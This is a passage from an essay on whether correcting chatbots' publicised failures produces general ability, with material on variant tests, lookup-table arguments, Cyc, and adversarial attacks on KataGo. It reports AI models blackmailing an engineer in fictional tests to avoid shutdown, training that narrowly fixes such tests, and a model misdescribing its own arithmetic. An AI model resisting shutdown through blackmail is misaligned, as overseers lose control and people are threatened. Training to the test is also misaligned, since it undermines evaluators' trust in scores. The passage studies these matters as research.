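The companies were changing their models too. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks compared the answers chatbots gave to a version of the question in March, April and May. DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May, after DeepSeek had updated it, but chorrocks does not know whether the company had targeted the question. Mistral's chatbot was right in two of its three modes in March, but in none of them in May, when it used a newer model.

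Either change could be luck, because each result comes from a single reply in a new chat, according to the project's website, *The Carwash Test*. In Opper's test, Kimi K2.5 chose driving in five of ten repeats, so trying it once on each of two days could easily have made it seem to have improved or declined.

Identical wording can also suggest a patch, but it doesn't prove there was one. When chorrocks turned off the reasoning feature in four versions of ChatGPT, all four gave the same reply, word for word. That reply recommended walking, which was the wrong answer, and nobody would write a wrong answer by hand as a patch.

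### Variants of the car-wash question

The most careful variant tests are in *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the answer "drive" is ambiguous evidence, because a model could give it after noticing that the car must be there, or because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to such questions. If someone is only going to the car wash to buy a gift card, a model that considers whether the car is needed will recommend walking, while a model that has learned the safe answer will still recommend driving.

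They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit reverses the right answer. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which is much easier to carry. Five people judged each version to confirm that the edit reversed the answer they preferred. Li and colleagues then measured each model's selectivity:

*S* = *p*ₐ − *p*ᵣ

Here *p*ₐ is how often the model chooses the more demanding option, such as driving, when the hidden requirement applies, and *p*ᵣ is how often it does so when the requirement doesn't apply. A perfect model has a selectivity of 1. A model that always says "drive" has a selectivity of 0, even though it gets every question right where the answer is to drive.

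In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the demanding option nearly every time it was needed, but also 18 percent of the time when it wasn't, for a selectivity of 0.82. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity at 0.88, about the same as the human judges' 0.87. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. A model that preferred the demanding option whether or not it was needed would have scored near 0, so these models were mostly responding to the hidden requirement.

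They still had trouble with questions like the original one, in which something has to be at the destination. Together, the ten models chose the demanding option only 73 percent of the time on these questions, compared with at least 92 percent on the other kinds. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46 percent of the time on average. A correct answer about the car wash is therefore weak evidence that a model will get the tyre question right.

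Li and colleagues also show that an overall score can make a correction look better than it is. They told models to list the conditions necessary for the user's goal before answering. With this instruction, Llama 4 Scout answered 58 percent of a larger, less carefully matched set of 500 prompts correctly in all ten attempts, up from 51 percent. But on the prompts with a hidden requirement, which the instruction was meant to help with, its score fell from 67 to 57 percent. The overall gain came from prompts where the requirement didn't apply. The same instruction raised GPT-5.4's score on the 500 prompts by 9 points but did not improve its selectivity on the matched pairs.

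In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,145 related trap questions, such as one about a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 percent of the time. This score doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept questions that had caused a strong model to fail. Models could often state the relevant fact when asked about it without the distracting details, so learning more facts might not have helped them.

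These results fit a pattern in research on language models' errors. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) report that when developers reduce a bias in one context, it often returns in another.

### A narrow correction that the makers described

It is much easier to suspect a company of patching a publicised failure than to prove it, and DeepSeek's change is only grounds for suspicion. Anthropic, however, has described a narrow correction of its own in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The correction addressed a failure of conduct, not intelligence, but the problem of telling a patch from a general improvement is the same.

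In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average across three such tests. Kutasov and colleagues trained copies of it further to see what would reduce the misbehavior.

The first training set had about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in dilemmas very like the tests, and it reduced misbehaviour only to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 percent, and almost three times as much of this training reduced it to about 1 percent.

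They also tried examples in which the user, not the AI, had an ethical problem and asked for advice, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer that followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude. These examples worked as well on the tests as the largest set of dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to follow the principles more closely, the model misbehaved 19 percent of the time.

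The dilemma training and the advice training both brought misbehaviour close to zero on the three tests, so the tests could not distinguish them. According to Kutasov and colleagues, training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, whereas the model trained on advice did better there too. Training on such dilemmas also made the tests less useful, since a good score no longer showed that the model would behave well elsewhere.

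Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in other ways too, so the experiments on copies of Sonnet 4 are better evidence. Still, this is a documented case of a company training on close copies of a publicised failure. Kutasov and colleagues write that doing so is "likely to narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem".

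A list of the examples a company added would not always show how widely they will help. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models trained on identical examples can adopt different values, depending on which explanatory documents they had learned from beforehand. The same examples could therefore be a patch for one model and a general improvement for another, so somebody has to test each model.

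## Could a machine made only of stored answers pass every test?

The narrowest patch stores the right answer to one question. If a chatbot's makers could do this for every possible question, they would have a lookup table, a program that only retrieves stored answers. Variant tests would not expose it, because the makers would have stored an answer to every variant. Most people think such a machine would be unintelligent, which suggests that passing tests can't prove intelligence. But the machine would be far too big to build, so a real chatbot that passes a long and unpredictable test must be doing something other than retrieving stored answers.

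### Block's machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) contains the best-known version of the argument. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass a Turing test lasting an hour:

1. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous.
2. A huge team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
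3. The programmers store the list in the machine.
4. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
5. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It carries on in this way until the hour is over.

This machine would not repeat ELIZA's mistake, because its list would include conversations in which somebody says hello after 50 minutes, along with what Aunt Bertha would reply. Yet Block thought that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer had to think of any clever pun it makes.

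Block was attacking the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. His machine has this capacity for an hour, but he argued that it has no intelligence, so the capacity can't be enough. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, though he did not think the processing had to be like ours. He wrote that if we met Martians who talked and acted as we do but whose minds worked differently, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

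One objection is that every program owes its abilities to its programmers. Block replied that if people gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own whatever our parents did. He added in a footnote that his machine is unintelligent because its processing is so simple, and that it would be no cleverer if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without programmers.

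Block also described a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. His play is no evidence of his own ability, and anyone can expose him by making him play a single game. But no question asked within the hour could expose Block's machine, because its programmers have already stored an answer to every one.

### How big would the table be?

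Suppose the judge types only 100 words during the whole test, and that at each place there are 20 acceptable next words. The number of different things the judge could type is

20¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹³⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could hold a complete reply, the machine would need the atoms of 10⁵⁰ universes. It would run out of atoms in our universe at the judge's 62nd word.

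Block's own estimate was much larger. He started from a published figure of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, guessed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and assumed that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each remark instead of every sensible reply. The number of conversations would then depend only on the judge's 50 sentences, but on Block's figures there would still be 10⁷⁵⁰.

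He suggested that programmers might shrink the table further with tricks like ELIZA's, such as having Aunt Bertha get bored or chatter on without listening. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argued that such tricks would hardly help. He estimated that a judge who may type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly using the 10,000 most common words, could make about 10³⁶⁷ different remarks at each turn. Over 50 turns, the table would need more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries.

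One way to shrink the table of stored conversations is to save the judge's name and insert it into later replies, instead of storing a separate set of conversations for every name. But a program that does this is no longer just looking up answers. McDermott thought that nobody could make the table small enough without working out how people use meaning, context and changes of topic in conversation, which AI researchers were already trying to do.

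### Looking up sums and adding

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a book that told him which Chinese characters to write in reply to any Chinese message. People outside would think he knew Chinese, though he understood none of it. Levesque objected that whether Searle would understand Chinese depends on what is in the book. *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, which Levesque wrote before he proposed the Winograd schemas, uses arithmetic to show how much the size of a table of stored answers matters.

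He asked the reader to imagine instead somebody who can't add but has to give the sum of any twenty ten-digit numbers. This person has a book, Book A, that lists the answer for every possible set of numbers. Somebody who looks up the answer there is not adding, any more than if they had phoned a friend for it. But the book needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it can't exist. A partial book with 10²⁰ entries, about the most people could store in 2009, would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list of twenty numbers.

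Book B is a pamphlet with a small table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying digits. Levesque argued that anyone who memorises it has learned to add, even if they don't know that the symbols stand for numbers. With perhaps one more page, the method would work for lists of any length.

What we can learn from a right answer therefore depends on how hard the test is. There are only 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so someone who always adds two such numbers correctly might be using a gigantic table. Someone who always adds twenty of them correctly can't be using one, because there are too many combinations to store.

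Levesque thought that holding an unrestricted conversation in Chinese would be much harder to fake than adding twenty numbers. That is a good reason to rule out a lookup table, but the comparison with addition is less convincing as a reason to rule out every other method that works without understanding, which he also wanted to do. We know what addition is, so we can recognise even an odd method as a way of adding if it works for every list. We have no equally clear account of what it takes to understand Chinese, and Levesque admitted that we can "only wave our hands" about what Searle's book would contain.

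### How long a test would expose a lookup table?

A machine made of stored answers could pass only a very short test, according to the computer scientist Stuart Shieber. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he compared the Turing test to a procedure from computer science in which somebody asks random questions until the chance of being fooled is tiny. The questioner never needs to see how the other side finds its answers.

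His argument starts with sampling. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly in no more than half of all possible conversations. If a judge tries *k* conversations chosen at random, the chance that the machine does well in over three quarters of them is less than

e^(−*k*/16)

This chance is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that keeps passing almost certainly has a general capacity to respond sensibly, including in conversations nobody has tried.

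Shieber then asked how much a machine would have to store to have this capacity by memory alone. He calculated that the observable universe can't hold more than 10²⁰⁰ bits. A lookup table doubles in size with each extra bit in the conversation, so a table that filled the universe could handle a conversation of only about 670 bits. English carries about five bits per word, so the table would run out after about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would cover only about 800 words.

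Shieber's later calculations for *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) allowed for the time a signal takes to fetch an answer from a distant part of the table, which reduced the limit to 27 seconds. A more realistic table, with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, could handle 5.6 seconds of conversation, or about 19 words.

These limits apply only if the makers can't predict the questions. Shieber pointed out that a judge who sticks to topics a program is known to handle well can produce an impressive transcript that is worthless as evidence. Someone who reads only the transcript can't tell, because they don't know how the judge chose the questions. Right answers to a critic's published list have the same weakness. A 15-entry table could answer the 15 questions that GPT-4 got right in 2023, though GPT-4 was not such a table.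 A large table of answers to popular questions might also do quite well in everyday use, where people often ask the same things.

### Is it enough that the machine is logically possible?

Block knew that his machine was too big to build, but argued that it only had to be logically possible. The view he was attacking is about what intelligence is, so one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute it. Similarly, if somebody defines triangles as shapes with three equal sides, we can refute the definition by describing a triangle with unequal sides, without building one.

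He also suggested that the machine might be physically possible if matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible and can store unlimited information in a small space. Shieber answered that physics limits how much information a region can hold, even if matter is infinitely divisible.

Another way to rescue the view is to say that a machine is intelligent if it responds sensibly without needing a table that grows explosively with the length of the conversation. But this definition mentions how the machine works, which Block counted as conceding his point. Shieber accepted that Block was right in principle, but argued that a conversation can show, with a tiny chance of error, that a machine meets this condition. A machine that relied on such a table would soon run out of answers.

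Both arguments can succeed. Block showed that giving sensible answers is not the same as being intelligent, while Shieber showed that sensible answers can still be good evidence of intelligence. The philosopher James Moor had also argued that passing the Turing test is evidence of intelligence, not a definition of it. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* mentions as an advantage of this reading that a machine's poor performance in later games can still count against it. To judge actual chatbots, we need to know what the evidence supports, and we can ignore a machine too large to fit in the universe.

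McDermott doubted that Block's machine would be unintelligent. He imagined an intelligent program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. Programmers often make software faster by automatically rewriting it without changing what it does, such as by replacing an instruction to repeat a step three times with three copies of the step. If the program only has to run for an hour, enough rewriting of this kind would turn it into Block's table. McDermott asked at what point the program would stop being intelligent, and found no plausible answer.

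But a gradual change can still destroy something, just as a man can go bald even though nobody can say which lost hair made him bald. The rewriting keeps the program's answers the same while removing most of the processing, and Block and his opponents disagree about whether intelligence depends on that processing. McDermott's argument does show that we should not put much trust in our first reaction to the machine, because we tend to picture a clerk looking things up in a big book, when the machine would have more parts than anyone can imagine.

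### Is a language model a giant lookup table?

Taken literally, the charge that a chatbot only looks up stored answers is false. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and, very generously, that each one could store a complete answer. If 20 words are acceptable at each position in a prompt, there are about 500 billion possible nine-word prompts and 10 trillion ten-word prompts. The model would have too few parameters to store an answer to every ten-word prompt, and people give these models prompts thousands of words long.

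This calculation shows only that a model must use the same parameters for many different inputs, and even ELIZA used a short list of rules to respond to an endless number of sentences. To show that a system has a more interesting ability, we need good answers to questions that nobody could have stored. Language models have given many such answers. For example, the best models that Zhang and colleagues tested did about as well on newly written school mathematics problems as on published ones.

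Critics who call a model a lookup table may mean only that it has memorised a lot, which is true. Researchers have got language models to reproduce passages from their training text word for word. But a model that can recite one puzzle and its solution may still be able to work out the answers to others.

A system can also combine memory with calculation. Levesque imagined a third book, Book C, for someone who has a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The book explains how to add twenty such numbers by using the device repeatedly. Levesque counted this as real addition because we add in the same way, using a much smaller table of single-digit sums that we learned as children. Finding memorised material in a language model therefore doesn't show that the model only retrieves stored answers.

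A more plausible charge is that models find the most similar examples in their training text and adapt the answers. The size argument can't rule this out, because a program like that could be fairly small. Its success would depend on how it measured similarity. If it compared only the words, the car-wash question would look like many other questions about short trips, and the program would recommend walking. To answer correctly, it would have to account for the fact that the car has to go too. A program that could reliably detect such differences would be doing much more than retrieving examples.

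Rapaport accepts another common description of language models, "super-autocomplete", as a first approximation. It is a fair description of the task, but it explains little about how the model does it, because Block's machine and a novelist also continue a text.

None of this shows that language models are intelligent. A pocket calculator isn't a lookup table either, and it can add numbers that nobody has added before, but it can only do arithmetic.

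## Can many patches add up to a general ability?

Many corrections can add up to a general ability if the learner uses each one to improve its idea of the underlying rule. If it only stores the corrected answers, it will keep failing on cases nobody has corrected. An intelligent learner and a growing list of exceptions can both improve one failure at a time, so improving this way doesn't show whether a chatbot is intelligent.

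### Learning a rule from corrections

In 1987, the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved that a program can learn certain rules perfectly from a limited number of corrections. The rules sort strings of letters, such as "abba", into those that fit and those that don't. They are called finite-state rules because someone reading a string one letter at a time can apply them by keeping track of a fixed number of situations, or states. For example, the rule "the string has an even number of a's" needs two states, because the reader only has to remember whether the number of a's so far is even or odd.

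The learner knows which letters can occur, but not the rule. It can ask a teacher whether a particular string fits, and it can guess the whole rule. If a guess is wrong, the teacher gives a counterexample, a string that the guess misclassifies. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) illustrates this with poker. If a learner guesses that a hand wins whenever it has two or three cards of equal value, the teacher can reply with a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks.

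University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* explains Angluin's method. If the only letters are a and b and the rule is "an even number of a's", the learner proceeds like this:

1. It asks about the empty string, which has no letters. This fits, because zero is even.
2. It asks about "b", which also fits. So far, a b seems to make no difference.
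3. It asks about "a", which doesn't fit, so the learner adds a second state.
4. It asks about "aa", which fits, and "ab", which doesn't. So a second a seems to lead back to the first state, while a b seems to change nothing.
5. It guesses that every a switches between the two states, that every b leaves the state alone, and that a string fits if the reader ends in the first state.

The guess is right. After five questions and no corrections, the learner can classify every possible string, including those with a billion letters.

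A harder rule shows what the learner does with a correction. Suppose a string fits if dividing its number of b's by four leaves a remainder of three, so strings with three, seven or eleven b's fit. The learner's first few questions all get the answer no, so it guesses that no string fits. The teacher corrects it with "bbb". The learner searches "bbb" for the place where its guess went wrong and finds that it has to treat "b" differently from the empty string, because adding "bb" to "b" produces a string that fits, but adding it to the empty string doesn't. The learner now has two states, but neither accepts any string, so it guesses again that no string fits.

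The teacher can therefore give "bbb" as a counterexample again. This time the learner finds the two missing states, and its third guess is right for every string. Someone who had retested only "bbb" after the first correction would have thought that the learner had learned nothing, when it was halfway to the rule.

Every wrong guess leads the learner to at least one new state, and it never has more states than the simplest version of the rule needs. If that version has *m* states, the learner makes at most *m* guesses. If there are *k* letters and the longest counterexample has *n* of them, the number of questions it asks about individual strings is at most about

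*m*²(1 + *k*) + *m* log₂ *n*

*Angluin's Algorithm for Learning Regular Sets* (Aparanji) gives an example in which two counterexamples, "bb" and "abb", are enough to teach the rule that the numbers of a's and b's must both be even.

### A learner that only memorises

Now suppose a learner starts by guessing that no string fits the rule and adds every counterexample to a list of exceptions. If the rule is "an even number of a's", the teacher can keep correcting it forever, first on the empty string, then on "b", "aa", "bb" and so on. The learner would need 1,048,576 corrections to be right about every string of up to 20 letters, and it would still be wrong about half of the strings with 21 letters. It is building a smaller version of Block's machine, which stores one answer for each input.

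Some tasks force even the best learner to learn from corrections nearly one at a time. Angluin considers a rule that only one secret string of *n* zeros and ones fits. If each guess has to name a single string, the teacher can answer a wrong guess by saying that the string doesn't fit, which rules out only that string. The learner may therefore need 2ⁿ − 1 guesses to find the secret. Irregular verbs are a little like this, since learning that "go" becomes "went" doesn't help with "buy". A learner that needs a separate correction for each such verb may still be intelligent.

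Angluin's result doesn't show that enough complaints will make a chatbot intelligent. Her method assumes that the rule to be learned is finite-state, and nobody has a comparable description of general intelligence. It also relies on a teacher who can compare each guess with the whole rule. When the teacher can't do that, Angluin suggests testing the guess on random examples, which usually produces a rule that is nearly right.

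The learner also has to ask its own questions. Lecture notes from the University of Warsaw point out that it could instead guess every finite-state rule in turn, but this could take far too long. According to *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples*, no method that relies on counterexamples alone can learn all these rules in a reasonable time. A critic who publishes only a chatbot's failures supplies only counterexamples.

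### Cyc

The AI researcher Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to give a computer common sense by writing it all down. He thought AI programs broke down outside their specialty because they lacked the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. His staff wrote this knowledge in a formal language, one statement at a time, and a reasoning program combined the statements to reach conclusions that nobody had entered. Lenat expected Cyc would eventually know enough to learn mostly by reading.

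In their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville recount how Cyc failed when processing a story about a man called Fred who was shaving. Cyc contained the statement that people have no electrical parts, but it treated Fred and his electric razor as a single thing, "FredWhileShaving", which did have electrical parts. It therefore generated a question about whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving.

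Lenat's staff could have corrected this by adding that a tool in someone's hand is not part of their body. But a person with a pacemaker does have an electrical part, so the staff would also have had to qualify the statement about people. Each new statement is more useful than a stored answer because it can lead to many correct conclusions, but it can also produce new mistakes when Cyc combines it with other statements.

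Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of Cyc puts its total at about 30 million statements and 2,000 person-years of work. Cyc found some commercial customers, but it never became able to learn mostly by reading. Lenat, who died in 2023, kept defending the approach. In his last year, he and Marcus wrote a paper arguing that language models could learn from Cyc, partly because Cyc can show each step of its reasoning.

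Cyc doesn't prove that hand-written corrections could never be enough, since someone can always say that it needed more of them. But when Cyc failed, a person had to work out what was missing and how to state it generally, and Cyc got little better at doing this itself.

### KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and learned by playing against itself. It plays better when it searches more positions before each move, and at 4,096 positions per move it is much stronger than the best human players.

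In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Their first attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which let the attacker end the game while ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker was so weak at Go in general that even human amateurs could beat it.

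The researchers then wrote a patch that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The patch blocked the passing trick, but a new attacker trained against the patched program found another. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. The new attacker won 95.7 percent of games against the patched KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It also won 72 percent against the unpatched version at ten million positions per move, so the patch had not created the weakness.

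KataGo's developer, David Wu, already knew that Go programs had trouble with rings. He wrote in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that he had found the same weakness in other programs when he tested them in about 2020 or 2021. From December 2022, he had KataGo start a small share of its training games from positions that already contained rings. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023 KataGo, playing without search, could beat the original ring attacker in 94.1 percent of games.

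That would have looked like a complete repair to anyone who retested only the known attack. But researchers gave the attacker more training, and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried several defences and trained new attackers against each of them:

| Defence | Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
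| Training on rings until December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Adding newer attacks, until May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 512 | 81% |
| The same nine rounds | 4,096 | 4% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did some good. According to *Beyond the Board*, the attacker that won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version won only 27 percent when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. After the nine rounds of training, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, and the newly trained attacker had little success once KataGo searched more deeply. But another attacker, from the final round, still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 positions per move.

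Most of the new attacks used rings again but varied their size, their position or the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues write that people find these differences subtle and can defend against all the versions about equally well. KataGo had learned to deal with particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule that a ring can be captured like any other group. In one unrelated attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. That attacker won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version when that version searched 512 positions per move.

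Wu suspected that the type of network was to blame. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points on the board, so it might count a group's empty neighbours by passing a running total from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, the total could keep circulating and count the same empty points repeatedly, making the ring look safe. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried a network that can relate distant points directly. They had to train a new Go program from scratch, and it was weak against rings too. They now suspect that the cause may be training by self-play, because a program that plays only itself may never face an opponent that exploits its mistake.

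Training KataGo to stop one fixed attack takes little computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defences, so a more efficient way to find varied attacks might eventually produce a KataGo that nobody can trick. Many patches would then have added up to a general ability, but so far KataGo has learned less from each set of examples than a person would learn from one example.

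KataGo is still extremely good at Go. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start in each game, according to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He won the last game by avoiding fights and building territory, not by using a trick. A program can have a broad ability and still have a gap that years of corrections haven't closed.

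### Rules inside neural networks

Researchers can sometimes look inside a network to see whether it has memorised answers or learned a method. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a small network on addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so that 100 plus 20 makes 7. The network saw only 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums during training.

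At first it memorised. It got the training sums right and nearly all the others wrong. The researchers kept training it on the same sums, and much later it began to get the others right too. By then it had learned to treat numbers as positions on circles and to add them by combining rotations. To judge whether *c* is the right answer to *a* + *b*, it calculates waves of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

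for a few whole numbers *k*. Each wave reaches its highest value, 1, when *c* is correct. Adding several waves makes the correct answer stand out from the rest.

The network's scores on new sums improved quite suddenly, but Nanda and colleagues found that the general method had been developing gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Training penalised large parameters, which favoured the general method because it could produce the right answers with smaller ones. Eventually, training removed most of what the network had memorised. So the same few thousand examples first produced something like a list of patches and then a general rule, though nobody had pointed out any of the network's failures on the other sums.

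In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several large language models relied on a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules, to do arithmetic. For example, one part of a network might respond when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, while another responds to a pattern in one of the numbers. Each rule makes some answers more likely, and usually only the right answer gets enough support from the rules combined.

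Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model. When the model adds 36 and 59, one part of the network estimates the total at about 92, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. The last-digit rule also helps with other tasks, such as working out the year a journal published a particular volume. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

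These partial rules are much broader than patches. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, so 100 rules are enough to give the last digit of the sum of any two whole numbers, however long. But a rule about answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with adding ten-digit numbers. A collection of partial rules can therefore work very well on familiar kinds of sums but fail on longer ones, where the school method would still work.

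It is also hard to tell a collection of rules from a single method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied some of the same models as Nikankin's team and concluded that the models add by combining rotations, much as Nanda's small network does. Both descriptions may be partly right, because a rotation that repeats every ten numbers is one way to keep track of the last digit.

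### Is the human mind a collection of fixes?

Defenders of chatbots can point out that nobody designed the human mind from scratch either. In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), the biologist François Jacob compared evolution to a tinkerer who makes things from whatever is lying around, whereas an engineer starts with a plan and suitable materials. Lungs, for example, developed from part of a fish's gullet. Jacob thought the human brain evolved in the same way, with newer parts added on top of older ones, and compared this to putting a jet engine on a horse cart. Neuroscientists now think the older parts kept changing as well, but they agree that the human brain evolved through changes to earlier brains.

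Marcus made the same case at length in *Kluge* (2008), whose title is an engineer's word for a clumsy solution that works. One of his examples is memory. A computer stores each item at an address and can go straight to it, but people find memories through cues and context. This is why a driver who uses the same car park every day may walk to yesterday's space.

Alexander used a similar idea to argue against Marcus in 2022. He suggested that the brain starts by predicting simple patterns, then adds layers of abstraction to predict them better, until some layers work like formal logic. On this view, a model of the world is just the deepest kind of pattern-matching, and a large enough network could develop one without anyone building it in. He called GPT-3 a "trash heap of patterns" that could sometimes reason logically, "just like me".

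He gave two reasons for this view. If one part of the brain dies, another can often take over its work, so the parts may not need very different designs. And humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only about five million years ago, which seems long enough to enlarge a brain but too short to evolve a fundamentally new kind. Alexander was "close to 50-50" on whether he was right, and objected mainly to Marcus treating the matter as settled.

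A long series of fixes can produce general intelligence, since evolution built the human mind that way. Marcus can accept this and still deny that language models are intelligent, because he thinks evolution, though clumsy, gave people abilities the models lack, such as reasoning with abstract rules.

Evolution's fixes are also unlike most patches. A mutation tends to spread if, on balance, it helps its carriers have more surviving offspring, so a change that solved one problem and caused several others would usually die out. Genes also can't hold an answer for every situation, because the human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, which is less than a gigabyte of information. Much of what evolution improved was people's ability to learn. A better training method for a chatbot is a similar kind of improvement, as were the changes Turing planned for his child machine,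 but a thousand extra examples of one trick question are not.

### Learning from a few examples

However the mind came about, people can learn many new things without a long series of corrections. Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to tell novice Go players how to defend against the ring attack. A novice can then apply that one explanation to big or small rings in any corner. KataGo's training included ring positions for more than a year, but a slightly different ring could still beat it.

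The comparison is a little unfair to KataGo, because it can't understand an explanation and the novice has spent a lifetime learning about shapes. KataGo's network also stays the same while an attacker plays against it, whereas a person who had lost a ring would watch for the next one. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while attackers look for weaknesses, which would give it a similar chance to adapt.

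Language models can use an explanation given in a conversation. Alexander mentioned that GPT-3 could use a made-up word in a sentence after someone had told it what the word meant, although its makers had not planned this ability. But a conversation doesn't change a model's parameters, so the user will have to explain the word again in the next conversation unless the software around the model saves a note or the developers retrain the model.

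## What does a mistake show, when people make mistakes too?

A mistake is good evidence that a system lacks an ability only if a system with the ability would probably have got the answer right. People who know how to do something often still fail at it because they are tired, rushed or confused by the question. Chatbots can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, and critics have to rule these out before they conclude that the ability is missing. Defenders who blame another obstacle should show that the chatbot succeeds once that obstacle is removed.

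### Competence and performance

Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does in a given trial under given conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has slipped, whereas an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

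Psychologists try to tell such cases apart by removing obstacles that might hide an ability. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them puppet shows instead, babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, so his vocal tract was not the only problem.

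### Testing people and machines under matched conditions

Firestone recommends the same approach for machines, with examples from image recognition. Researchers can make a program mistake a cat for a dog by changing a picture so slightly that people see no difference. But the program receives the exact value of every pixel, while the human eye blurs fine detail. One team therefore looked for changes that would still fool programs after the picture had passed through a simulated retina. The altered cat looked like a dog to people too, at least at a glance.

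People may also have an unfair advantage. One program labelled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from the same kind of list, those people agreed with the programs' strange labels more often than they would have by chance.

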